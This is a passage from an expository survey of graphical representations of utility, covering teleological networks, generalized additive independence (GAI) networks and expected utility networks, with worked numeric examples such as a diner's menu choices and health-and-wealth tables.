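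The chain also requires money's share to be 0.25 for all satisfaction that doesn't come from the bike, whether or not it involves motorcycles. This is less plausible because races and magazines cost money. Money might account for half of his other pleasures from motorcycles but only a quarter of his pleasures unrelated to motorcycles. In that case the network would need a direct arrow from the love of motorcycles to money, or separate nodes for the races and magazines.

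If he stops loving motorcycles, all his satisfaction comes from the last four rows, whose weights sum to 0.4. The bike's share falls from 0.34 to 0.1, and money's share falls from 0.437 to 0.122/0.4 = 0.305. The conditional shares for the bike and for money stay the same, so a change in one basic desire affects shares throughout the network without anyone having to rewrite the other tables.

The weights alone do not determine which way the arrows point. A network from money to the bike and from the bike to the love of motorcycles fits the same eight weights, starting with u(money) = 0.437 and u(bike | money) = 0.272/0.437, or about 0.62. Purpose settles the direction, as causes do for fire and smoke, because he wants money for the sake of the bike, not the other way around.

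### Where the factor sets become strange

The raffle in the table looks odd because riding the bike is presumably just as much fun whether he bought it or won it, so buying and winning are hardly separate sources of his satisfaction. The number 0.8 is easier to understand as the probability that, if he ever gets the bike, he will have paid for it. But that probability would be one of his beliefs, and a utility network should contain only his desires.

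Shoham says that we shouldn't worry about whether a node is an event, a set of factors or both, because what matters is the meaning of the links. He calls an event and a set of factors co-extensive when they define each other. "Owning a motorcycle" could then be both a condition the person might be in and a group of satisfactions. But the number 0.8 means something different under each reading, so whoever supplies it needs to know which reading to use.

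Another problem is that Shoham's description does not link the two loves at the top, and in a Bayesian network two unlinked variables without parents are independent. Independence is reasonable for burglaries and earthquakes, which can happen on the same night. But for sets of factors, it means that the weight of their overlap equals the product of their weights. If the love of motorcycles has weight 0.6 and the love of art has weight 0.3, exactly 0.18 of the person's satisfaction must come from both loves at once. There is no reason to expect this figure, even if he admires motorcycles as sculpture.

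If the two loves are separate sources of satisfaction, the overlap is zero and they are strongly dependent, because satisfaction that comes from one does not come from the other. A modeller could replace them with a single node, "source of satisfaction", whose values are motorcycles, art and everything else. This fixes the mathematics, but every node below would then have the same parent instead of its own purpose, which would make the network much less intuitive.

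### Asking why something matters

Decision analysts also draw networks of purposes. In his 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking*, Ralph Keeney argued that people should begin a decision by working out their values, since the alternatives are only means of achieving them. In a later column of the same title for oil and gas engineers, he distinguishes fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves, from means objectives, which matter only because they help achieve fundamental ones.

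His example is a pipeline. Following the authorised safety procedures is a means to good construction, and good construction is a means to fewer accidents in operation. Having fewer accidents helps prevent deaths and environmental damage, which are fundamental objectives. It also keeps the pipeline running more of the time, which lowers repair costs and raises revenue. One means can therefore serve several ends, just as money serves both the bike and the painting.

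To find such links, Keeney tells people to ask why they care about each value on their list. According to the blog post *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018), the decision analysts Clemen and Reilly teach a version of the same question, "Why Is That Important?", and pair it with "How can this objective be achieved?", which leads from an end to its means. If we asked the motorcyclist why money matters, he would mention the bike and the painting. If we then asked why the bike matters, he would mention his love of motorcycles, and he might have no reason beyond that. A person would choose the parents in a teleological network by asking why each thing matters, which seems about as natural as asking what can set off an alarm. Analysts' use of the question supports Shoham's claim that the pattern is familiar, though it doesn't show that people's answers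 are complete or accurate.

Clemen and Reilly also ask what a person means by an objective and what more general objective it is an aspect of. These questions concern a different relation, that of part to whole. *Value Focused Thinking*, a summary of Keeney's book posted on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of child deaths in car accidents. Preventing them matters because preventing human deaths matters, but it is a part of that aim and not a means to it. Keeney therefore uses a hierarchy for parts and a separate network for means. Shoham uses the same arrow for both. Money is clearly a means to the bike, but enjoying the paintings in a museum is closer to being part of satisfying a love of art.

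Keeney also warns against scoring alternatives on means objectives as well as fundamental ones, because this counts the same benefit twice. A network can include both means and ends without double counting, because each is a set of factors and each factor can be counted once. In the motorcycle example, the shares of the love of motorcycles, the bike and money add up to 0.6 + 0.34 + 0.437 = 1.377, but many factors belong to more than one of these sets. Counting each factor once gives a combined weight of 0.73, since only the walk in the park, with weight 0.27, lies outside all three sets.

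### Instrumental and final value

Philosophers similarly distinguish instrumental value from final value. The EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* defines instrumental value as the value something has because of its effects on other things. Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake. The same thing can have both kinds of value. For example, the motorcyclist might want money for the bike and also simply enjoy being rich.

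Final value is easy to confuse with intrinsic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* includes "in itself" and "for its own sake" among the phrases philosophers use for intrinsic value. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that we should separate the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness from the contrast between ends and means. On the account in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), intrinsic value depends on a thing's internal properties, while final value is value for its own sake, and several philosophers hold that a thing can have final value without intrinsic value.

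A perfect copy of the de Kooning would look the same, so part of the original's value depends on who painted it. That value is extrinsic because it doesn't come from the painting's internal properties. Yet a collector may want the original for its own sake and not as a means to anything else. A teleological arrow in the network therefore has to follow the distinction between ends and means. A modeller who mistook all extrinsic value for instrumental value would look for a further purpose that the collector doesn't have.

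The numbers don't identify final value either. In the chain, the bike provides 0.1 of the satisfaction that does not come from the love of motorcycles. The person might value owning the bike for its own sake or for a purpose missing from the network, such as impressing the neighbours. One has to ask him which it is.

### When a belief changes

The main objection to teleology is that the worth of a means depends on what a person believes it will achieve. Suppose that satisfying his love of art is worth 0.3 to a person, and that he thinks a museum visit has a 0.9 chance of satisfying it and is otherwise worth nothing. The visit is then worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If he reads that most of the paintings are in storage and lowers the chance to 0.3, the visit is worth only 0.09. He loves art as much as before, but the modeller still has to change the number on the arrow from art to the museum, because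 that number depends on his beliefs as well as his desires.

In *Expected Utility Networks*, first presented in 1999, La Mura and Shoham (2013) accept that the value of a means depends on beliefs. They point out that the utility of catching a particular cab generally depends on the chance that another will come and the chance of rain. They call one variable "purely instrumental" to another if it makes no difference in itself but affects the other's probability. Their networks have separate links for probability and utility, and a purely instrumental variable is connected to its end only by a probability link. If the person cares about the museum only as a way of satisfying his love of art, the arrow Shoham had drawn in his utility network becomes a probability link.

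This makes it easier to ask people about their preferences. Someone can compare complete outcomes, such as getting home dry by cab and getting home wet on foot, without estimating the chance of rain. The person needs the probabilities only later, to calculate the value of waiting for a cab. With a teleological network, the person would have to state the value of the cab as a means, which they could not do without some idea of the weather.

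Shoham could reply that teleological arrows show how desires derive from one another while beliefs stay fixed. Bayesian networks also hold only while background conditions stay fixed, and subjective conditional utility was always about changes in taste. One use he intended was in a program that reasons about another agent's preferences in bargaining. If the program learned that a customer no longer cared about motorcycles, it could lower its estimates of how much the customer values the bike, the magazine and money, and keep its estimate for the museum unchanged. It would not need a separate account of the customer's beliefs as long as these stayed the same.

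The reply also gives a way to tell a change of taste from a change of belief. If the person stops loving art, both the museum and the de Kooning lose value to him. If he hears that the museum's paintings are in storage, the museum loses value but owning the de Kooning remains as attractive as before. Teleology therefore helps describe a person's desires at one time and predict which would weaken together if a basic desire disappeared.

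Purpose works much less well for separating desires from beliefs. Each time someone learned a relevant fact, we would have to change the numbers in a network that is supposed to describe only his preferences. Once we know his final ends and his beliefs about how to achieve them, we can calculate the value of the means, so the arrows from ends to means add nothing to our knowledge of his basic desires. Arrows from a whole to its parts depend less on beliefs. For example, seeing great paintings can remain part of satisfying his love of art whatever he believes about the museum's opening hours.

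Shoham considered joining a Bayesian network and a utility network into a "bi-network". In the simple version, the calculations in the two halves are separate, so the news about the paintings would not change the museum's share in the utility network. He also imagined a version in which the two halves share nodes and one can condition probabilities on utilities and vice versa. That version would be a natural way to represent the value of a means, but he left it for future work.

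### Using causality itself

Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, argues that causal beliefs should constrain which values depend on which others. In his example, taking a headache pill is worth more to someone with a headache, but only because they believe that the pill relieves headaches. If they discovered that it had no effect, its value to them should no longer depend on whether they had a headache. He writes that in a causal network, probability flows from causes to effects and value flows from effects back to causes.

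His rule is that once we fix a variable's direct effects, its value does not depend on anything else in the network except possibly its own causes. For example, an antibiotic can relieve symptoms but also cause an adverse reaction, which is more likely in patients with a certain risk factor. The risk factor matters when a doctor decides whether to give the drug, but it no longer affects the drug's value once we specify whether the patient gets relief and whether they have the reaction. The rule applies only if the network includes all the shared effects of its variables. If the modeller left out the adverse reaction, the risk factor would seem to affect the drug's value for no reason.

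For the motorcyclist, the causal chain runs from money to the bike and from the bike to the pleasure of riding. Vassend's rule implies that the value of money, given the bike, does not depend on the pleasure of riding. This closely resembles Shoham's claim that money is independent of the love of motorcycles once we know about the bike, although the arrows point the other way. The two authors mean different things by conditional value, however. For Vassend, the value of x given y is the extra value that x adds once y is already there:

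u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

If the person wants money only to buy the bike, the money adds nothing once he has the bike. In the illustrative chain, by contrast, money has a share of 0.8 when all his utility comes from the bike.

Vassend's approach handles changes of belief better. If the museum visit becomes less likely to satisfy the love of art, its expected utility falls but the utility terms stay the same. If the modeller discovers that a causal arrow doesn't exist, they revise only the term for the variable at its tail, because each term depends on a variable and its direct effects. However, the arrows now describe the world, or the person's picture of it, so the approach doesn't provide a counterpart to causality. Vassend also proposes his rule as a standard for rational values and offers no evidence that people's actual values follow it.

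Both purpose and causality can help to explain the health and wealth table, in which wealth is worth more to a healthy agent. If the agent wants health and wealth partly so that he can travel, each is more useful when he has the other. This explanation fails when two things matter together for their own sake. Someone who thinks that happiness is good only in virtuous people need not want virtue as a means to happiness, or either as a means to some further effect. Asking about his purposes can show that he values both as ends, but not why the value of one depends on the other.

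Teleology seems to have attracted almost no discussion since 1997. Vassend cites La Mura and Shoham's work on expected utility networks but not the paper that proposed teleology. La Mura and Shoham cite only Shoham's companion paper on utility distributions. They do not mention teleology, and the links in their networks are undirected.

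## Undirected graphs: utility as a sum of overlapping terms

Two years before Shoham proposed teleology, Bacchus and Grove drew utility functions as graphs without arrows. Their graph has a node for each attribute and a link between two attributes when the agent cares how their values are combined. Health and wealth would be linked, because the agent in the earlier table prefers to have them together. Caring about a combination has no direction, so drawing the graph doesn't require a counterpart to cause and effect.

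### Independence once something else is fixed

Additive independence rarely holds across a whole set of attributes, because most attributes interact with at least one other. Bacchus and Grove therefore used a weaker condition, conditional additive independence, which decision analysts had defined but hardly developed.

A menu used by Gonzales, Perny and Queiroz, in *GAI-Networks*, shows how it works. A diner cares most about matching the wine to the main course, with red for meat and white for fish. Less strongly, the diner prefers meat to fish. The diner also prefers ice cream after meat, because cake would be too heavy, but cake after fish. These utilities fit:

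| Main course and wine | With ice cream | With cake |
|---|---|---|
| Meat, red | 7 | 6 |
| Meat, white | 3 | 2 |
| Fish, white | 4 | 5 |
| Fish, red | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the main course is meat. A lottery with equal chances of red wine with ice cream and white wine with cake has expected utility (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5. If we swap the desserts, the expected utility is (6 + 3)/2, which is also 4.5. With fish, both lotteries have expected utility 2.5. So once the main course is fixed, the diner doesn't care how wine and dessert are paired. But with ice cream for dessert, equal chances of meat with red and fish with white have expected utility 5.5, while equal chances of meat with white and fish with red have only 1.5, so the diner does care how wine and main course are paired.

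In general, let X, Y and Z be sets that together contain every attribute once. X and Y are conditionally additively independent given Z if, whatever value Z is fixed at, the agent cares only about the separate probabilities of X and Y. Bacchus and Grove note that this holds exactly when

u(X, Y, Z) = f(X, Z) + g(Z, Y)

This is because, when Z is fixed at one value, ordinary additive independence makes utility a sum of a term for X and a term for Y. These terms may change when Z changes, so each needs Z as a second argument. Conversely, fixing Z in the formula leaves a plain sum. For the diner, f gives 6 to meat with red, 2 to meat with white, 4 to fish with white and 0 to fish with red, while g gives 1 to meat with ice cream and to fish with cake, and 0 to the other two pairs.

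### From independences to a graph

The diner's graph is a line that connects wine to main course and main course to dessert. A set Z separates X from Y in a graph if every path from X to Y passes through Z, so here the main course separates the wine from the dessert.

Bacchus and Grove proved two theorems about such graphs. First, every utility function has an undirected graph whose separations are exactly the function's conditional additive independences. Second, a graph's separations are all true independences if and only if the utility function is a sum of terms, one for each maximal clique. A clique is a set of attributes that are all linked to one another, and it is maximal if no other attribute could join it. The diner's graph has two maximal cliques, main course with wine and main course with dessert, which correspond to f and g.

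Both proofs rest on a lemma. Suppose that we can write u as a sum in which no term contains both wine and dessert, and also as a sum in which no term contains both wine and starter. Then some single sum avoids both pairs at once. Bacchus and Grove leave out the proof, but the alternating sums that gave the weights of goals earlier supply one. Choose any reference outcome, such as meat, red wine and ice cream. For each set S of attributes, define an interaction term:

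m(S) = the sum, over all subsets T of S, of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × u(the outcome with every attribute outside T reset to its reference value)

These terms always add up to the utility of the outcome. The term for white wine and cake is 2 − 3 − 6 + 7 = 0, because wine and dessert don't interact when the main course is meat.

Now suppose that u can be written as a sum in which no term contains both wine and dessert. Each term lacks at least one of the two, and resetting the missing attribute does not change the term, so its contributions to the alternating sum cancel in pairs. Every interaction term that contains both wine and dessert must therefore be zero. The same argument applies to any other combination of attributes that is absent from every term of some sum for u, so the non-zero interaction terms contain none of these combinations.

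The theorems follow quickly if we link two attributes whenever some non-zero interaction term contains both. When Z separates X from Y, no non-zero term contains attributes from both X and Y, so we can group the terms into f(X, Z) and g(Z, Y). When X and Y are independent given Z, every term containing attributes from both X and Y is zero, so no link joins X to Y and Z separates them. The attributes in a non-zero term are all linked to one another, so they all lie in some maximal clique. Bacchus and Grove gave a longer proof of their separation theorem, checking five conditions that Pearl and Paz had shown to be necessary and sufficient for an exact undirected graph.

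Probability distributions don't always have an undirected graph that shows exactly which variables are independent. In the alarm network, news of the alarm makes burglary and earthquake dependent. An undirected graph with both linked to the alarm but not to each other would wrongly show them as independent given the alarm. Adding a link between them corrects this, but the graph then no longer shows that they are independent when nothing is known about the alarm.

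The problem does not arise for utilities because fixing one more attribute in a sum still leaves a sum. Two attributes that are conditionally additively independent therefore stay so when we fix more attributes. This is also why these graphs have no arrows. Independences can determine an arrow's direction only through v-structures, which conditional additive independence never produces, so any arrows between attributes must be based on something else.

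### The triangle

Bacchus and Grove warn that the contrast with probability is "a bit misleading", because a graph can capture conditional additive independence perfectly while that condition itself captures rather little. They show this with a utility function over three attributes:

u(x, y, z) = f(x, y) + g(y, z) + h(x, z)

A cook has ten starters, ten main courses and ten desserts, and wants every two courses to go well together. Three tables of 100 numbers, one for each pair of courses, describe the cook's preferences over all 1,000 menus. But because every pair interacts, the graph is a triangle with one maximal clique, so a decomposition based on the graph still needs the full table of 1,000 numbers.

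Generalized additive independence, or GAI, does capture the saving. Groups of attributes, which may overlap, are generalized additively independent if the agent is indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities to the combinations within each group. This holds exactly when utility is a sum with one term for each group. Conditional additive independence is the special case of two groups that share Z.

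A party with three possible guests illustrates what the condition rules out. One lottery gives probability 1/4 to nobody coming and 1/4 to each of the three pairs. Another gives 1/4 to each guest coming alone and 1/4 to all three coming. For any two guests, both lotteries give probability 1/4 to both coming, to neither coming, and to each coming without the other. A host who cares only about individual guests and how each pair gets on is therefore indifferent between the lotteries. If the host instead assigns utility 1 to all three coming and 0 to every other outcome, the first lottery has expected utility 0 and the second has 1/4. With three yes/no attributes, terms for pairs suffice exactly when the two lotteries have equal expected utility.

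The decision theorist Peter Fishburn introduced the idea in 1967 under the name "interdependent value additivity". Bacchus and Grove coined the current name. They had not seen the condition stated in this form, and they derived the sum from another of Fishburn's theorems, which covers additive independence when some outcomes are impossible. They treated each group, such as "starter and main course" or "main course and dessert", as a single attribute. Many combinations of these new attributes are impossible because they include two different main courses, but Fishburn's theorem still applies to the rest.

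Overlapping groups of attributes can express preferences that a sum of one-attribute terms can't. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2016) describes a school that pays special attention to science. Among students with 40 in mathematics, the school ranks one with 90 in physics and 60 in languages above one with those two marks reversed. Among students with 80 in mathematics, it reverses this ranking. A term for mathematics and physics plus a term for mathematics and languages can represent both rankings.

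### Networks of groups

*GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation* (Gonzales and Perny 2005, first presented in 2004) drew the groups themselves as nodes. Each node of a GAI network holds one group's table, and each link is labeled with the attributes its two groups share. If two groups share attributes, the network must connect them by a path of groups that all contain those attributes. The links have no direction because, as Gonzales and colleagues point out, they represent overlaps between sets, which are mutual.

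Consider a traveller who has ten evenings to plan and can go out or stay in on each. The traveller cares about each evening and about whether two late nights come in a row, but nothing else interacts. Utility is then a chain of nine terms:

u(x₁, …, x₁₀) = f₁(x₁, x₂) + f₂(x₂, x₃) + … + f₉(x₉, x₁₀)

A full table has 1,024 values, while the nine tables have four each, or 36 in all. Because the tables overlap, the traveller needs only 20 interaction terms: one constant, ten numbers for single evenings and nine for neighbouring pairs. The zero and unit can be chosen freely, which leaves 18 free numbers instead of 1,022. A Bayesian network that forms a chain of ten yes/no variables has 19 free numbers instead of 1,023, so the saving for utilities is practically the same, without arrows.

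Networks with loops are less convenient because the standard algorithms work on trees. Suppose four attributes with ten values each interact in a ring, the first with the second, the second with the third, the third with the fourth, and the fourth with the first. Four tables of 100 numbers can store the utilities. To use the algorithms, Gonzales and Perny convert the ring into two overlapping groups of three attributes, each with a table of 1,000 numbers. The total of 2,000 is still smaller than the 10,000 in the full table, but the converted network no longer shows some independences that the modeller already knew. The same conversion turns the cook's triangle back into a single table of 1,000 numbers.

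### What a sum saves in computation

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the attributes are correlated. If illness or bad weather might upset the traveller's plans, we can calculate the expected utility from the probabilities of the four combinations for each pair of neighbouring evenings. That takes 36 products instead of 1,024.

A product of one-attribute terms may be just as compact, but it lacks this advantage. In the product form of the health and wealth table, health multiplies utility by 3 and wealth multiplies it by 2. Suppose the agent has an even chance of having both or neither. The average factors are 2 for health and 1.5 for wealth, and their product is 3, but the expected utility is (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5. To calculate it, we need the joint probabilities of health and wealth.

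Bacchus and Grove connect the sum to join trees, which are commonly used to calculate probabilities in a Bayesian network. A join tree groups the variables into overlapping clusters and stores a joint distribution for each cluster. If, for each utility term, some cluster contains all its attributes, those distributions already provide the probabilities needed for the expected utility, so calculating it takes almost no extra computation.

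The alarm network has the clusters {Burglary, Earthquake, Alarm}, {Alarm, John calls} and {Alarm, Mary calls}. Suppose the owner particularly dislikes a call from John when there has been no burglary. This requires a utility term for Burglary and John's call, but no cluster contains both. Adding Burglary to John's cluster solves the problem but doubles the cluster's size from four entries to eight. The savings are therefore greatest when the utility graph resembles the probability graph. Researchers had already used sums of this kind to speed up calculations in influence diagrams, which combine decisions, chance events and utilities in one graph. Bacchus and Grove added an account of which preferences justify such a sum.

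A sum also makes it easier to find the best outcome. For the traveller, we can record the best choice for the first evening given each choice for the second, then the best choices for the first two given each choice for the third, and so on to the end of the chain. Gonzales and Perny apply this method in *GAI Networks for Decision Making under Certainty* to an example with eight attributes and 1,440 outcomes, where the utility tables contain only 37 numbers. The best outcome has utility 44. Adding the highest entry from each table would give 49, but no outcome achieves this because those entries require different values for attributes that the tables share.

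*Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings* describes applications in which each interaction with a user may last at most a quarter of a second, even when the program searches a vast set of products. To speed up the search in networks with large groups, Dubus, Gonzales and Perny, in *Fast Recommendations using GAI Models*, use a simpler function that is never lower than the true utility. Their program lists outcomes in descending order of this function and calculates the true utility of each. It stops when the best true utility so far is at least as high as the function's value for the latest outcome, because no later outcome can do better. The method always finds the best outcome, and in their experiments it was much faster on large problems.

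### Tables that have no meaning alone

The main weakness of the approach is that the tables are not unique. We can add any function of a shared attribute to one table and subtract it from another without changing the utility of any outcome. For the diner, suppose we add 3 to the fish entries in the table for main course and wine, and subtract 3 from the fish entries in the table for main course and dessert:

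| Entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meat, red | 6 | 6 |
| Meat, white | 2 | 2 |
| Fish, white | 4 | 7 |
| Fish, red | 0 | 3 |
| Meat, ice cream | 1 | 1 |
| Meat, cake | 0 | 0 |
| Fish, cake | 1 | −2 |
| Fish, ice cream | 0 | −3 |

Fish with white wine and cake is worth 4 + 1 = 5 before the change and 7 − 2 = 5 after it, and the other seven menus also keep their utilities. But the highest entry in the wine table moves from meat with red to fish with white. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2005) gives a similar case in which entries of 10 and 5 become 5 and 10.

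The difference between two entries in a table is meaningful only when the shared attributes are held fixed. With meat, red wine scores 4 more than white in both versions, and the diner does value it that much more. The difference between an entry for meat and an entry for fish doesn't measure a difference in value to the diner, because part of the main course's value may be in the other table.

A conditional probability table doesn't have this problem. The entry of 0.90 for John's call given the alarm is a claim about John, which the owner could check by counting how often he rings when the alarm sounds. The probabilities of calling and not calling must sum to one for each state of the alarm, so we can't move part of John's table into Mary's. If we wrote the same distribution as a product over an undirected graph, we could multiply John's factor by any positive function of the alarm and divide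 Mary's by the same function without changing the distribution. The arrows of a Bayesian network therefore help give each table its own meaning, whether or not they follow causes. An undirected utility graph has no rule that gives each term its own meaning in this way.

Fishburn offered a partial remedy, which is to measure everything against a reference outcome. For the diner, take red wine and ice cream as the reference values:

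u(main, wine, dessert) = u(main, wine, ice cream) + [u(main, red, dessert) − u(main, red, ice cream)]

The wine table now contains the utilities of the four menus with ice cream: 7 and 3 for meat with red and white wine, and 0 and 4 for fish with red and white. The dessert table contains the effect of replacing ice cream with cake, which is −1 after meat and +1 after fish. Every number now refers to complete menus. But if we start with the dessert table instead, it contains the utilities of the four menus with red wine, and the wine table contains only the effect of replacing red with white, which is −4 for meat and +4 for fish. The diner's preference between meat and fish has then moved from the wine table to the dessert table, although nothing about the diner has changed. Gonzales and Perny's paper on certainty shows that for a tree-shaped network, fixing an order of the groups and a reference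 outcome can make the tables unique up to their common unit, given a technical condition on the preferences.

Even with a reference outcome, a table can suggest the opposite of what the agent wants. Grabisch and Labreuche use the function

U = x₂ + x₁x₃ + max(x₁, x₂)

For non-negative values, U never falls when an attribute increases. With zero as the reference value of each attribute, Fishburn's construction gives the terms 2x₂, x₁x₃ + x₁ and −min(x₁, x₂). Someone who looked only at the last term would think the agent dislikes the first two attributes. Grabisch and Labreuche conclude that the terms of a GAI model have "no intrinsic semantics".

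They also prove that a better choice of terms exists in many cases. Their theorem covers models with finitely many attribute values and terms of at most two attributes, where the agent ranks the values of each attribute in the same order regardless of the other attributes' values. Such a utility function always has a decomposition into non-negative terms that never fall when an attribute improves. This prevents misleading signs and lets a program check each small table separately instead of comparing an exponentially growing number of outcomes. The theorem doesn't apply to the diner, whose ranking of the wines depends on the main course. In the later paper *Well-formed decompositions of Generalized Additive Independence models*, Grabisch, Labreuche and Ridaoui still call non-uniqueness a fundamental problem and propose a standard form for models with terms of at most two attributes.

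### Where the groups come from

All these methods assume that someone knows which attributes belong together. Bacchus and Grove thought it unreasonable to look for generalized additive independence directly, and expected people to build the graph from simpler judgments of conditional additive independence. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014), which applies the model to auctions of goods with several features, points to the same advantage in their result, which builds the whole sum from local conditions on two sets at a time. *Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making* (2024) instead presents a method that learns from data both which attributes interact and the terms themselves, while keeping the utility function as simple as possible.

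Neither approach explains why particular attributes interact. Vassend presents his causal rule as a more principled basis for choosing the groups, because it specifies when beliefs about causes justify splitting value into a sum. The rule is less helpful for complete outcomes such as the diner's eight menus, whose utilities don't depend on beliefs about causes.

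## Expected utility networks: independence as a constant ratio

The additive methods split a utility function into a sum, while a Bayesian network splits a probability distribution into a product. La Mura and Shoham suspected that this mismatch was why earlier proposals, including Shoham's own additive factors, had done little to simplify decisions. An agent chooses between actions by their expected utilities, which combine probabilities with utilities and may not split up even when the probabilities and utilities each do. La Mura and Shoham therefore defined a multiplicative form of independence for utilities, like that for probabilities, and built expected utility networks on it.

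### Ratios to a reference outcome

The definition starts from a reference value for each attribute. For a set of attributes M, let x be the values of M in some outcome and x⁰ their reference values:

w(x | the rest) = u(x, the rest) / u(x⁰, the rest)

This ceteris paribus comparison gives the factor by which utility changes when the attributes in M move from their reference values and all the others stay fixed. La Mura and Shoham interpret it as the intensity of the agent's preference for x. M is *u-independent* of some other attributes, given the remaining ones, if w does not depend on those other attributes. All utilities must be positive.

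They illustrate the definition with two versions of the health and wealth example:

| Outcome | Product version | Sum version |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Wealthy, not healthy | 2 | 2 |
| Healthy, not wealthy | 3 | 3 |
| Healthy and wealthy | 6 | 4 |

In the product version, wealth doubles the agent's utility in both sickness and health, so the two attributes are u-independent. In the sum version, wealth doubles utility in sickness and multiplies it by only 4/3 in health, but it adds 1 in both cases, so the attributes are additively independent. In a two-by-two table, u-independence requires the diagonals to have equal products, and additive independence requires them to have equal sums. The product version has 6 × 1 = 3 × 2 but 6 + 1 ≠ 3 + 2, and the sum version has 4 + 1 = 3 + 2 but 4 × 1 ≠ 3 × 2. Both versions satisfy classical utility independence.

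Like probabilistic independence, u-independence is always mutual. If 6/3 = 2/1, then 6/2 = 3/1, so when health does not affect the ratio for wealth, wealth does not affect the ratio for health.

### Two kinds of link

An expected utility network has one node for each attribute and two kinds of undirected link, one for probability and one for utility. Each node stores utility and probability ratios for every combination of its neighbours' values. To find the utility of an outcome, we start from the reference outcome and change one attribute at a time, multiplying by the utility ratio at each step. Starting from "neither", adding health multiplies utility by 3 and then adding wealth multiplies it by 2, which gives 6.

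The savings are similar to those of the additive graphs. If a traveller plans ten evenings and the ratio for each depends only on the evenings just before and after it, 19 ratios determine all 1,024 utilities up to their unit. That is one more than the 18 numbers the additive chain needed once the zero and unit were fixed, because the ratios depend on where the zero is.

La Mura and Shoham prove that any utility function paired with any strictly positive probability distribution has a "perfect map", a graph in which separation by utility links exactly matches the u-independences and separation by probability links exactly matches the probabilistic ones. For utilities, the result also follows from Bacchus and Grove's theorem for sums, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum.

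The theorem covers only independence statements that mention every variable. For probabilities, this makes it consistent with the burglar alarm, whose independences no undirected graph can fully show. The theorem covers "given the alarm, John's call is independent of everything else" but not "burglaries and earthquakes are independent when nothing is known about the alarm". The network therefore leaves out the kind of independence that determines the direction of arrows in a Bayesian network.

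La Mura (2013), in *Game Networks*, acknowledges that expected utility networks are of limited use for modelling because they do not capture causal relationships. His networks extend the idea to several agents, with directed probability links and undirected utility links. He calls the utility links "teleological", a term Shoham used earlier, but an undirected link cannot show which of two things the agent wants for the sake of the other.

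### Making decisions separately

To compare actions, La Mura and Shoham extend utility from complete outcomes to events. The utility of an event is the agent's expected utility if the event is true:

u(E) = the sum, over all outcomes x in E, of u(x) × p(x | E)

Expected utility networks use utilities scaled so that the agent's overall expected utility is 1. An event is good if its utility is above 1 and bad if it is below. Suppose the four outcomes in the product version are equally likely. Their average utility is 3, so we divide each utility by 3. The utility of being healthy is then 1.5, the utility of being wealthy is 4/3, and the utility of being both is 2, which is the product of the other two.

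Events E and F are *conditionally expected utility independent* given G if this pattern holds once G is true:

u(E and F | G) = u(E | G) × u(F | G), where u(E | G) = u(E and G) / u(G)

Under the main theorem, two sets of attributes B and C are conditionally expected utility independent given a third set A if A separates them in both the probability graph and the utility graph. Independence can fail if either separation is missing. In the sum version with equally likely outcomes, the utilities of health and wealth are 1.4 and 1.2, whose product is 1.68, but the utility of having both is 1.6. The product version also fails if health and wealth are correlated. If having both and having neither each have probability 0.4, and the other two outcomes 0.1 each, the separate utilities multiply to about 2.58, but the utility of having both is 1.82.

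La Mura and Shoham conclude that the agent can delegate such decisions. Suppose someone has separate budgets for exercise and investments. The exercise plan determines the probability p of health, the investment plan determines the probability r of wealth, and the two are independent. In the product version, before rescaling, the expected utility is (1 + 2p)(1 + r), so one adviser can maximise p and another r, and neither needs to know what the other is doing. La Mura and Shoham suggest that economists could use such independences to decide how an organisation should divide its work.

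The absence of a utility link is not enough for delegation, because one attribute may be what La Mura and Shoham call purely instrumental to another. Suppose the agent doesn't care about being vaccinated as such, so w = 1 for vaccination, but a vaccine raises the chance of health from 0.6 to 0.9. If health multiplies utility by 3, then

u(vaccinated) / u(not vaccinated) = (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) / (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1) = 2.8 / 2.2, or about 1.27

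Vaccination and health have no utility link, but an adviser on vaccination still has to know that the agent values health. If the vaccine had no effect on health, the ratio would be 1 and the choice would make no difference.

La Mura and Shoham apply their framework to an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bid matters only because it affects who wins and at what price. If a bidder values the good at v and wins it at price m, her utility is (1 + v)/(1 + m) times what it would be if she lost. Raising her bid above a rival's bid of c turns a loss into a win at price c, which increases her utility only if c is less than v. Her best bid is therefore v, whatever she expects the rival to do. La Mura and Shoham calculate this directly, without their theorem, which assumes that every combination of values of the variables is possible. In an auction, some combinations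 are impossible because the bids determine the result.

Delegation also works for many preferences that are not u-independent. In the sum version, expected utility is 1 + 2p + r, so the same two advisers can still work separately, even if health and wealth are correlated, as long as each plan affects only its own probability. When the probabilities are independent, classical utility independence is enough, because the better exercise plan is then better at every level of wealth. La Mura and Shoham's criticism of additive methods is too strong on this point, because additive independence supports delegation under weaker assumptions about probability than u-independence does, although it covers different preferences.

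### Value divided by probability

Products do have an elegant connection with probability. La Mura and Shoham define the value of an event as v(E) = u(E) × p(E). On their scale, values are positive and the values of all outcomes sum to 1, so v obeys the rules of probability. Utility is then the ratio of two probability measures:

u(E) = v(E) / p(E)

For the product version with equally likely outcomes, the numbers are:

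| Outcome | Probability p | Value v | Utility v/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy and wealthy | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Healthy, not wealthy | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Wealthy, not healthy | 1/4 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/3 |

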